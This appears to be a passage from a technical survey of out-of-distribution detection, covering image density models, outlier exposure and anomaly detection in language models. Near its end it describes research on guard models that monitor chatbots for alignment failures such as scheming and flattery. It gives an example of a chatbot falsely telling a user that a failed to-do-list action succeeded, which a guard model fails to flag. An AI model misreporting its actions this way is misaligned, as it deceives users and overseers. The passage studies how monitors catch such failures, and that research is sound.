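Halving the contrast gives a v of 0.25 and a gain of 1,152 nats. The gap for house numbers is about 2,290 nats. A flow trained on photographs is much more complicated than a bell curve, but it could similarly assign higher likelihood to images that vary less than its training images.

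### The typicality test

In a 2019 follow-up, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that the mistake lay in using a one-sided threshold, not in the densities themselves. Normal images should lie in the model's typical set, where the density is close to its usual value, while house numbers might lie near a peak that the model almost never samples. This fits well with their observation that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on their model of clothing, yet the model never generated one.

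Their test decides whether a batch of M images comes from the same source as the training data:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images, with replacement, from a held-out set of normal images. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average −log p(x) and the entropy.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these differences fall below it.
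4. Flag a new batch if its difference is above the threshold.

The test works with any model whose density one can compute or approximate. With M = 1 it tests single images, but larger batches make it much more sensitive. In the grey static example, the log density of one image has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so a source whose average differs by 20 nats would be hard to notice from one image. The average over 25 images has a standard deviation of 7.8 nats, which makes the same difference more than two and a half standard deviations. A good result on batches is therefore weak evidence that the test would work in a camera system that has to check each photograph as it arrives.

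The test detected the anomalies in several of the cases where plain density had failed. But for the same pair of datasets, results varied drastically among Glow, the PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. The test also cannot detect anomalies at any batch size if their typical set lies inside the model's. This is more likely for a model with high entropy because its typical set is larger.

### Subtracting what any image would get

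Another explanation is that most of a density reflects low-level properties, such as how smooth an image is, which have little to do with what the image shows. A smooth image is easy to predict pixel by pixel, so almost any image model will give it a high density. The remedy is to compare two models:

log p_normal(x) − log p_general(x)

The second model should capture only the low-level properties, so that they cancel. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) describes how researchers have obtained such a model. Ren and colleagues trained it on perturbed versions of the normal images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained it on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures. Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor instead of a second neural network. The length of the compressed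 file in bits stands in for −log₂ p_general(x), since a good compressor produces short files for images that are common or simple.

The figures from Glow suggest why a ratio of two models' densities can detect anomalies that one model's density misses. House numbers take 2.389 bits per dimension to encode under the model trained on CIFAR-10, but only 2.057 under the model trained on house numbers. The ratio therefore favours the second model by about 1,020 bits per image, even though the first model assigns house numbers a higher density than its own training images. This is the most favourable case, because the second model was trained on the anomalies, and the difference would probably be smaller with a model trained on images in general.

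As with any likelihood ratio, the result depends on the assumed alternative, so an anomaly that the general model also describes badly could still pass as normal.

### A small leak of probability

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are wrong. Nobody would expect the CIFAR-10 source to produce a house number, however many images they drew from it, so a density threshold would detect every house number if the model were perfect.

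A model can be this wrong and still generate good images, as their example shows. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible anomalies. A perfect model gives each normal image a probability of 10⁻⁶. If another model gives 1% of the total probability to the anomalies, divided evenly, each anomaly gets 10⁻⁶ and each normal image gets 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every anomaly is then more probable than every normal image, so the AUROC is zero. Yet 99% of the model's samples are normal images, and the average log-likelihood of normal images is only 0.01 lower than under the perfect model. With 100 anomalies, giving them 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the log-likelihood drops by 0.0001.

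Nobody could spot a drop of 0.01 in practice, because Glow's average log density is already about 166 nats lower on CIFAR-10 test images than on its training images. Maximum likelihood training also favours models that spread their probability too widely, because it penalises a model without limit for giving zero density to something the source produces, but hardly at all for putting a little probability elsewhere.

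House numbers have densities about 10⁹⁹⁴ times too high, but their region could still hold very little of the model's probability, because volume in 3,072 dimensions can vary by similarly large factors. If house numbers occupied a region 0.47 times as wide as the normal one in every dimension, its volume would be smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁷. The region would then hold roughly 10⁻¹³ of the model's probability, so the model would practically never generate a house number. Zhang and colleagues consider such a difference in volume plausible because there are far more ways to arrange pixels into a rough texture than into a smooth one, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to measure for real images.

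### Which explanation does the evidence favour?

Under both the typical-set account and the misestimation account, the model gives house numbers a high density in a region with very little total probability. The accounts differ on whether that density is correct. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also give house numbers a high density under the typical-set account, but a density of zero under the misestimation account.

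The success of the typicality test does not settle whether the high densities are correct because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a test that rejects unusually high densities will flag house numbers either way. The success of likelihood ratios does not settle it either, because two models of the same design tend to make the same errors, and dividing one model's likelihood by the other's cancels them.

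Retraining gives more useful evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by training a flow directly to assign lower density to anomalies. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and found that the density of normal images did not fall. A model can therefore describe CIFAR-10 equally well without assigning high density to house numbers, but ordinary training happens not to find such a model. This does not prove that the true density of house numbers is zero, since normal images provide almost no information about a region they never occupy.

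The network's design also affects detection. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image, with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the difficult pairs even though the model fit normal images less well. If the high densities were a property of CIFAR-10 itself, we would not expect a less accurate model to remove them. The result makes more sense if convolutional layers learn local patterns, such as smooth patches, that carry over to other images. If so, the account based on low-level properties explains what kind of mistake the models make.

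Two results also count against relying on the model's own typical set. The theory behind the typicality test suggests estimating the entropy from the model's samples, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that detection was markedly better when they used the training images. For a perfect model, the two estimates would agree. Choi and colleagues got worse results testing for typicality among a flow's transformed vectors z than using a likelihood-based score that also accounts for disagreement within an ensemble.

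Two of Zhang and colleagues' arguments against the typical set are less convincing. One is that if house numbers could come from the CIFAR-10 source, a wrong model might detect them better than a perfect one. To demonstrate this, they treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model was clearly less accurate, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it was better at distinguishing the samples from photographs of faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. The result is sound, but it isn't absurd for a wrong model to detect anomalies better than a perfect one. The same thing happens in Li and colleagues' example with a single feature, and near anomalies often do overlap with normal inputs.

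They also call the typical set arbitrary. In the Stan example of repeated trials, it leaves out the most probable sequence, which is all successes. Replacing a typical sequence with that one gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so size and probability alone cannot justify the typical set. Someone who sees a thousand successes in a row still has good reason to suspect a broken machine, but that reason comes from a guess about likely faults.

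On balance, misestimation better explains why the models assign such high densities to house numbers, and typicality explains why they nevertheless don't generate them. The misestimation account assumes that the source could never produce a house number, an assumption Zhang and colleagues themselves call untestable. It is very reasonable for these pairs of datasets, but less so for an unusual dog that might or might not belong to a known breed.

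A better density model may not be a better anomaly detector. Density models are usually judged by average log-likelihood, which depends almost entirely on the regions where normal images are common. Detection depends on the regions around those, so even a large improvement in log-likelihood may leave detection unchanged.

### Scores other than density

A model of the inputs can score an input without estimating its density. Hodge and Austin describe a 1995 detector by Japkowicz and colleagues, who trained a network to reproduce normal inputs after passing them through a narrow middle layer. The network relies on the regularities of normal inputs, so it should reproduce an anomaly badly. The detector flags an input if too many of the network's outputs differ from the corresponding input values. Taylor and Addison later found such networks more accurate than Parzen windows at detecting novelty,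 but slow to train and dependent on settings that need tuning for each dataset.

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into an image through many small steps, and one can also follow the steps backwards from an image to noise. In 2024, Alvin Heng, Alexandre Thiery and Harold Soh proposed scoring an image by how quickly this path changes and how sharply it bends, and using a single diffusion model for many different normal sources. This score need not favour smooth images just because their density is high. But it is still a chosen statistic, and it will miss anomalies whose paths look ordinary.

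### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier models p(x|y) for every class and picks the class under which the input is most probable, adjusting for how common each class is. Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak built such classifiers in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), using diffusion models and models that predict an input piece by piece. These classifiers were less prone than discriminative ones to rely on shortcut features, such as a background that often appears with a class in the training data. A discriminative classifier can learn to use only the background if that is enough to predict the label, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole image.

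Those tests measured whether the classifier still chose the right label when conditions changed, such as when a familiar animal appeared against an unfamiliar background. A cat-and-dog classifier has no right label for an aeroplane, so generalising better in this way is not the same as detecting anomalies.

The class probabilities of a generative classifier don't show that the aeroplane is an anomaly either. Suppose the aeroplane's log density is −9,000 under the model of cats and −8,990 under the model of dogs, and that both classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives "dog" a probability of 99.995%, because only the difference of 10 nats matters, however small both densities are. Differences of this size arise easily with thousands of pixels, so a generative classifier can be at least as overconfident as an ordinary one.

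A generative classifier also estimates p(x), the denominator of Bayes' rule, by summing p(x|y)p(y) over the classes. A detector can use this estimate directly. But if the class models share Glow's bias towards smooth images, a picture of a clear blue sky with a tiny aeroplane in it might well get a higher estimate than most pictures of dogs.

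## Does it help to train on examples of anomalies?

Training on sample anomalies helps a great deal when later anomalies resemble the samples, and sometimes when they don't. A classifier that learns to separate normal inputs from those of another source has to learn the ratio of the two sources' densities, which it doesn't learn in ordinary training.

### A boundary that follows the density

Suppose half of the training inputs are normal, with density p(x), and the other half come from a background source with density q(x). The classifier outputs D(x), the probability that x is normal. At x, its average cross-entropy loss is proportional to

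−p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x))

The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best output is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Smyth's antenna monitor used Bayes' rule to calculate the same kind of probability from two densities that he had to specify beforehand. A classifier can learn that probability from samples of the two sources without estimating either density.

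If the background is uniform, q(x) is a constant c, and D(x) exceeds 50% exactly where p(x) exceeds c. The decision boundary is then a level set of the density, where p(x) equals c. Learning a boundary can therefore reveal part of the distribution when the boundary separates pets from uniform noise, though not when it separates cats from dogs. The classifier's full output gives p(x) up to the constant c, because D/(1 − D) equals p/q.

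One classifier separates normal data, drawn from the two bell curves at −2 and 2, from a uniform background between −50 and 50 (density 0.01). Its ideal output, the probability that a point is normal, is 95% at x = 2, 84% at x = 0, 18% at x = 5 and about 10⁻⁶⁹ at x = 20. It accepts everything between −4.45 and 4.45 as normal. The classifier that separated the two curves from each other assigned x = 20 to one of them with almost 100% probability.

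Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved a general version of this result. With ρ background samples for every normal one, the boundary lies where p(x) = ρq(x), so changing ρ moves it to a different contour. They also proved that a classifier's error rate approaches its minimum exactly when the region it accepts approaches the true level set. The error rate can therefore stand in for the distance to the true level set, which they knew of no reliable way to measure from normal test data alone. It is easy to estimate from normal test inputs and the known background.

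Engineers were already training classifiers against artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb, and the theorem justifies this if they choose the background distribution well. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the background helps define what counts as an anomaly, as it does in any likelihood ratio.

### Why uniform noise is a poor background for images

The theorem describes an ideal classifier, and approaching that ideal requires background samples close to the normal data. If normal inputs fill the middle half of the range in every dimension, then in two dimensions one uniformly drawn background sample in four falls among them. The proportion drops to one in 1,024 in ten dimensions, and to about one in 10⁹²⁵ for an image with 3,072 values.

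In practice, all the uniform noise anyone could generate looks like static. A network can tell it from photographs by a single cue, such as how similar neighbouring pixels are, but that cue doesn't separate a picture of a house number from a picture of a frog. The ideal classifier might still reject the house number, but no training example teaches the network to do so. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point, noting that filling a high-dimensional space would take massive amounts of noise.

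### Outlier exposure

In 2018, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed using a large collection of real images as the background, a method they called outlier exposure. The classifier still learns its K classes from normal images, and it also learns to be unsure about the sample anomalies. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = E_normal[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_samples[CE(f(x′), u)]

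Here CE is the cross-entropy, u gives every class a probability of 1/K, and α sets the weight of the second term. For a cat-and-dog network, a sample anomaly adds 0.69α to the loss if the network gives each class 50%, and 2.3α if it gives one of them 99%.

The same kind of calculation as before gives the best output. If q(x) is the density of the sample anomalies, it is

f_k(x) = [p(x) p(k|x) + α q(x)/K] / [p(x) + α q(x)]

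This is the formula that Meinke and Hein built from two mixtures of Gaussians, with r = p/(αq). Confidence now depends on how common an input is in the normal data relative to the sample anomalies. For an input that would otherwise be classified as a dog with certainty, confidence is 75% where p equals αq and 55% where αq is nine times p. Meinke and Hein could prove what happens far from the data because they calculated r from explicit densities. A network trained by outlier exposure has to learn r from samples, so its output could be anything in regions where the training set had neither normal inputs nor anomalies.

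An alternative is to add a class for "none of these". With the same weights, its ideal probability is αq/(p + αq). The added class lets the network distinguish a blurred photograph of a pet from a photograph of an aeroplane. Outlier exposure would ideally give both a 50% probability of "dog", whereas a network with the added class can split the probability for the blurred pet between "cat" and "dog" and assign the aeroplane to the new class.

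How well either version works depends heavily on the sample anomalies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already used essentially the same loss in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They trained one network on house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs as the sample anomalies, and another with the two datasets swapped. The table shows FPR@95 for softmax confidence.

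| Normal images | Sample anomalies | Test anomalies | Ordinary training | With sample anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 86.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% |
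| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Gaussian noise | 97.2% | 96.7% |

Both networks learned to reject the kind of anomaly they had trained on. The one trained with photographs of animals and vehicles as anomalies also rejected every other kind, probably because those photographs are so varied that anything other than a house number has something in common with them. The one trained with house numbers as anomalies became slightly worse at detecting other anomalous photographs, which a test on house numbers alone would not have shown.

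### Noise that fights back

Hein and colleagues preferred background images that didn't require guessing which photographs the network would encounter, so they used the same kind of blurred noise as in their tests of ordinary networks. Noise images made up half of every training batch, and the loss penalised the network's highest class probability on those images. They called this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

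The second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), changes every pixel of each noise image by up to 0.3, in 40 small steps, to find a nearby image on which the network is as confident as possible. It then trains the network to be less confident on that image. The altered noise in the last row of this AUROC table comes from a stronger search, with 200 steps.

| Normal images | Anomalies | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
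|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

Accuracy on normal images hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 network's error was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with ACET.

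The large gain on house numbers is surprising for a network whose only training examples of anomalies were noise. House numbers may have enough in common with blurred noise, such as smooth patches and little fine detail, for the training to help with both. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The network's average confidence there stayed at 76% under all three kinds of training. CEDA also failed completely on altered noise, so low confidence on a set of noise images doesn't imply low confidence on images very close to them.

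Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs far from the data also still applies to both methods. In their test with multiplied noise images, ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45 for the CIFAR-10 network, but such a factor always existed. When the images were brought back into the permitted range of pixel values, only 3.4% still had a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. For house numbers, the figure with ACET was 50%.

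### Generated samples near the edge of the data

Training on anomalies just outside the normal region may help a network learn where that region ends better than training on anomalies far from it. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two round clusters in a plane. They first scattered 100 sample anomalies over a square with sides of 100, and the trained network remained confident well outside the clusters. When they put the same number in a smaller square around the clusters, with sides of 40, the network was confident only on the clusters. They concluded that uncertainty at the edge might spread to everything beyond it.

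For images, Lee and colleagues generated the samples with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The generator is normally trained only to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Lee and colleagues also trained it to produce images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Images that resemble the training data but fit no class well should lie near the edge of that data. The GAN and the classifier train in turns, and the classifier learns to give low-confidence predictions on each new batch of generated images.

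With this method, the house-number network accepted 1.1% of LSUN images (photographs of scenes) as normal, down from 53.7%. The CIFAR-10 network still accepted 60.9%, down from 86.0%, but training on house numbers had not helped that network.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, questioned whether the generator finds the edge of the training data. In Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration, the generated points surrounded the clusters, but the classifier guiding the generator had already trained on samples placed by hand around them, which marked the edge. When Vernekar and colleagues trained everything from scratch on a similar problem, the generated points lay close to the clusters but left much of the edge uncovered, even after a lot of tuning.

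The generator misses parts of the edge in two dimensions because no term in the loss requires its points to surround the data. The loss scores each point on whether it is near the data and hard to classify, so the generator can do well by producing many points in the same few places. It is unlikely to cover the edge better in 3,072 dimensions.

### Why uncertainty at the edge does not spread

Training on sample anomalies may not be enough, even when they completely surround the normal data. Vernekar and colleagues placed anomalies by hand around two clusters, trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on them, and tested it on points from a larger square. The network made high-confidence predictions on many points far outside the ring of anomalies. Another network, trained on the same samples but with an added class for anomalies, assigned the far points to that class.

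This follows from how a ReLU network behaves far from its data, where each logit changes linearly along any ray from the origin. To stay unsure at any distance, the network would need exactly the same slope for all the known classes in every direction, and training on nearby samples doesn't enforce that. An added class only needs the largest slope, by any margin. The growing confidence that causes the problem with the known classes then helps detect anomalies, because it is confidence in the added class.

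Vernekar and colleagues admit they can't guarantee that training will give the added class the steepest slope everywhere. When they scattered the sample anomalies over the whole test square, both kinds of network worked. The evidence on images is also mixed. They acknowledge that Lee and colleagues got worse results with an added class, though they suspect the generated samples were to blame. They also acknowledge that training for uncertainty did better in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues.

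Later that year, in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), most of the same group replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder. They assumed that normal images lie close to a curved surface that its hidden variables trace out, and made two kinds of sample:

- They moved training images off the surface, in random directions perpendicular to it.
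- They stayed on the surface but moved to its sparsely populated edge, by choosing hidden variables just outside the range that covers 95% of a class.

A network with an added class then trained on both. With handwritten digits as the normal images, it accepted 1.6% of letters as normal, while the GAN method accepted 31%. With clothing as the normal images and digits as the anomalies, the figures were 4.1% and 87.4%. The method did worse on anomalies that were similar to the normal images. With the digits 0 to 4 as normal and 5 to 9 as anomalies, it accepted 23.0% of the anomalies, compared with 18.2% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary network.

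The number of directions is another obstacle. A digit image has 784 pixels and the autoencoder used eight hidden variables, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions at every training image. A few random directions were enough for these small grey images, but the group had not yet tried colour photographs.

### Closed regions

An ordinary output layer accepts inputs on one side of a flat surface in feature space. That half-space is an open region. Unlike a closed region, which has an edge in every direction, it extends forever, so a network can accept features no matter how far they are from those of any training image.

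Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, closed the region with a hypersphere loss. They treated all normal images as a single class and trained a network φ to separate them from sample anomalies. Instead of a weighted sum of the features, the probability that an image is normal is exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), which is 1 at the origin and falls in every direction. The cross-entropy loss then becomes

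‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image

−log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for a sample anomaly

The first line pulls normal images towards the origin. The second pushes anomalies away from it, strongly when they are close and hardly at all when they are far. The loss for an anomaly is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 but only 0.05 at a squared distance of 3. The squared distance is also the anomaly score. Images within a ball of radius 0.83 around the origin have a probability above 50% of being normal. Without sample anomalies, only the first line remains, which is the loss of an earlier method called Deep SVDD.

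A ball in feature space doesn't guarantee a closed region of inputs, because any property that the network ignores can still change without limit.

Equality separation, which Matthew Lau and colleagues proposed in 2023, lies between these two designs. A unit accepts an input if w · z + b is close to zero, so it accepts a strip around a flat surface instead of everything on one side. A single strip is still open because it has no ends, but it contains far fewer distant points than a half-plane does. A point 100 units from the origin of a plane, in a random direction, has a 50% chance of falling in a half-plane whose edge passes through the origin and about a 0.6% chance of falling in a strip of width 2 centred there. In n dimensions, forming a closed region takes at least n + 1 half-spaces, n strips or a single ball. In a plane, three half-planes can form a triangle, and two strips can cross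 to form a parallelogram.

### How few samples can be enough

Ruff and colleagues found that, on photographs, networks with open regions can do well with few sample anomalies, even though the samples can't cover everything a network ought to reject. In their main test, one class of a dataset was normal and the others were anomalies. The sample anomalies were random images from a broad collection that excluded the test classes. With all the samples, an ordinary two-class network had an average AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 and 0.977 on 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 0.959 and 0.973 for the hypersphere network. With only 64 sample anomalies, the ordinary network could beat the best earlier result on the ImageNet test, which was 0.857.

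In the 2022 follow-up, Liznerski and colleagues found that it took 256 example anomalies to beat the best existing methods on ImageNet. A single well-chosen image was enough for an AUROC of 0.793, but one has to know which image to choose. The hypersphere had the advantage when samples were uninformative or numbered fewer than 32, so a closed region seems most useful when the samples are poor.

Ruff and colleagues suspected that photographs are such good sample anomalies because each contains patterns at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. To test this, they blurred 64 sample anomalies by increasing amounts. Even slight blurring sharply reduced detection on ImageNet. With handwritten digits, which have little fine texture, the hypersphere network did better than the ordinary one at every level of blur.

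These tests favor the method in one way, because the anomalies and the samples are both photographs of everyday objects and animals, even though no class appears in both. Liznerski and colleagues identified several cases where a few random photographs aren't enough. The method needs more samples when the normal data combine many classes, as they do for most classifiers. Random photographs also provide little information about defects in manufactured parts, where the normal images might show good screws and the anomalies damaged ones.

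Researchers have also specified the background in words. If dogs are the normal class, CLIP can compare a photograph with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of something", and the probability it assigns to the second phrase is the anomaly score. This method set new records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any training images for the task. However, CLIP had already been trained on 400 million captioned images, which may well have included the kinds of objects used as anomalies.

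### Accuracy on unusual pictures of known classes

Outlier exposure can make a classifier worse at its original task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using small photographs from other ImageNet classes as the sample anomalies. Outlier exposure improved detection for most sets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the samples. It also reduced accuracy on normal test images, and by more than 10% on shifted images, which show the same classes under different conditions, including noisy, foggy and blurred versions of the test images and pictures from other collections.

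A user usually wants a classifier to recognise a dog in fog, and training it to be unsure about a broad range of images can make it worse at this. Part of the fall may be specific to this experiment, since the two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain many ImageNet pictures. The network may have learned to be unsure about anything that looked like an ImageNet photograph. Hein and colleagues saw no comparable loss on normal test images when they trained on noise, but they did not test shifted images.

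The benefit can also shrink on larger problems. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark that compared many methods under the same conditions, found that outlier exposure clearly led on near anomalies when the normal images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It lost most of that lead when the normal images came from 200 ImageNet classes.

### Keyboards and porcupines

Li and colleagues also tested how far an added "none of these" class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. The anomalies were the other 96 classes.

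The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than anything in the added class. The best output for such a network depends on p/(p + q), but both densities are nearly zero for a hamster, so the training data don't determine what the output should be. The network has to extrapolate, and the features that separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, such as fur, place the hamster on the porcupine side of the decision boundary.

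Two classes of anomalies is a very small sample. A large collection of photographs would have included other small furry animals, which would probably have fixed the mistake with the hamster. But it would also have made the hamster a foreseen anomaly, and Li and colleagues point out that in uses such as self-driving cars, the anomalies are different each time.

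## Do language models know when a text is unlike their training data?

A language model can calculate how probable any text is, which an ordinary classifier cannot do for its inputs. Low probability is a sign that a text is unlike the training data, but an unreliable one, because probability also depends on the text's length and how predictable the wording is. When developers turn a language model into a classifier by training it on labels, it has the same problems as the cat-and-dog network.

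### The probability of a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each prediction is ordinary classification, with a softmax over every token in the vocabulary. But each token then becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the model ends up predicting the entire text. By the chain rule of probability,

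p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

Because tokens are discrete, a language model assigns a text x a probability p(x) rather than a density. Re-encoding the text without losing information therefore doesn't change p(x), whereas re-encoding an image can change its density.

Length distorts this probability, since each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. Suppose a model gives each token of an ordinary 20-token sentence a probability of 20%, and each token of a 5-token string of gibberish 1%. The sentence has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ and the gibberish 10⁻¹⁰, so the gibberish is about 10,000 times more probable. The usual correction is perplexity, which averages over the tokens:

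perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

This gives 5 for the sentence and 100 for the gibberish. But a single strange token may barely change the average. In a 200-token text with a perplexity of 5, replacing one token with one that has a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to 5.3.

Common phrasing distorts both measures. A copyright notice or a line repeated fifty times is easy to predict, much as smooth images are for image models. A list of surnames is hard to predict, even for a model trained on thousands of such lists. Probability is also divided among alternatives. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of the individual breeds makes each dog look 100 times more anomalous than each cat. Similarly, each wording of a commonplace message may have a low probability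 if people can word it in a thousand ways.

### What perplexity and embeddings detect

Perplexity carries information about how similar a text is to the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this with OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences occurred in that text.

Whether text likelihood helps detect anomalies depends on how they differ from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared likelihood with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting changes in style or background and worse at detecting changes in meaning. Both methods generally failed on texts that researchers had designed to be difficult.

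The alternative is to measure distances between embeddings, the activation vectors a model uses to represent tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The anomalies were Reddit posts, chat conversations (SAMSum) and articles from other news sources. The table shows AUROC.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
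|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance, summary | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis distance, article | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours, article | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AP-OOD, article | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail. One reason is that PEGASUS models p(summary | article), which leaves out the probability of the article, just as p(y|x) leaves out p(x). A strange article can therefore lead to a very predictable summary. Ren and colleagues had observed that a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

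Embedding distances can also miss anomalies, because a text has one embedding per token and the usual method averages them before measuring the distance. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In anomalies, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

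AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a vector w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β w · z), so a larger β puts more of the weight on the tokens with the largest w · z. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, w · z is 2 and −2 for the two normal tokens, and their weighted average is 1.93. For both anomalous tokens w · z is 0, so their weighted average is 0, which distinguishes the anomalous text from the normal text.

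On the summarisation inputs, this lowered the average FPR@95 to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. But on English-to-French translation, it lowered the rate only to 70.4%, from 77.1% for the best earlier method. Embeddings therefore retain useful information about unfamiliar text, but a method that detects nearly all such text in one task may miss most of it in another.

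As with images, comparing two models can correct likelihood for patterns that most inputs share. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a score based on the ratio of a text's probability under a fine-tuned language model to its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. If the model is fine-tuned on a hospital's letters, "thank you for your message" should have little effect on the ratio, while a medical phrase that became more probable raises it, which is evidence that the text belongs with the letters. The survey also reports that a simple cosine distance between embeddings worked very well for the LLaMA models.

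Using the ratio requires choosing which training data count as normal. Developers first train a language model on a large, general collection of text, then train it further on a smaller set for a task such as summarising news. Recipes may be common in the general collection but absent from the smaller set, so a recipe can be an anomaly for the news summariser even though the original model was trained on many of them.

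### Classifiers and reward models

Developers usually build a text classifier by adding a small output layer to a language model and training the result on labelled examples. The class probabilities again don't include p(x), the probability of the text itself, although learning to predict text may have given the model features that help detect unfamiliar text.

BART, which was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of the caption-based pairs as normal, no better than flagging 5% of all inputs at random. Li and colleagues also tested it on QNLI, a second dataset from outside its training data, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Their main text says BART accepted above 92% of these pairs as normal, but their detailed results give 82.6% to 88.4%, depending on the score. Even the lower figures are poor, and they are harder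 to excuse than the caption results because BART's labels fit QNLI less well, since a question is not a claim that a sentence can support or contradict.

Reward models have a similar gap. These models score a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. They commonly learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt x, where people preferred response a to response b. The loss is

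−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt x to both responses' scores leaves the loss unchanged, as it does with a classifier's logits, so the level of the scores need not indicate whether the prompt is familiar. The comparisons do determine which familiar responses should score higher, but the score of a response unlike any that people compared is an extrapolation.

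The strongest recent test concerns guard models, which classify a chatbot's conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded several known kinds of failure. This let them control which failures were new to the models, which is practically impossible with commercial guard models trained on vast safety datasets. They then tested the models on seven of the excluded kinds, including extreme flattery, scheming and insecure code.

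In one example, a chatbot tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, the software returns an error, and the chatbot tells the user that it succeeded. In the guard model's training data, such calls to outside software always succeeded and appeared in conversations labelled safe, so the model accepts this conversation too.

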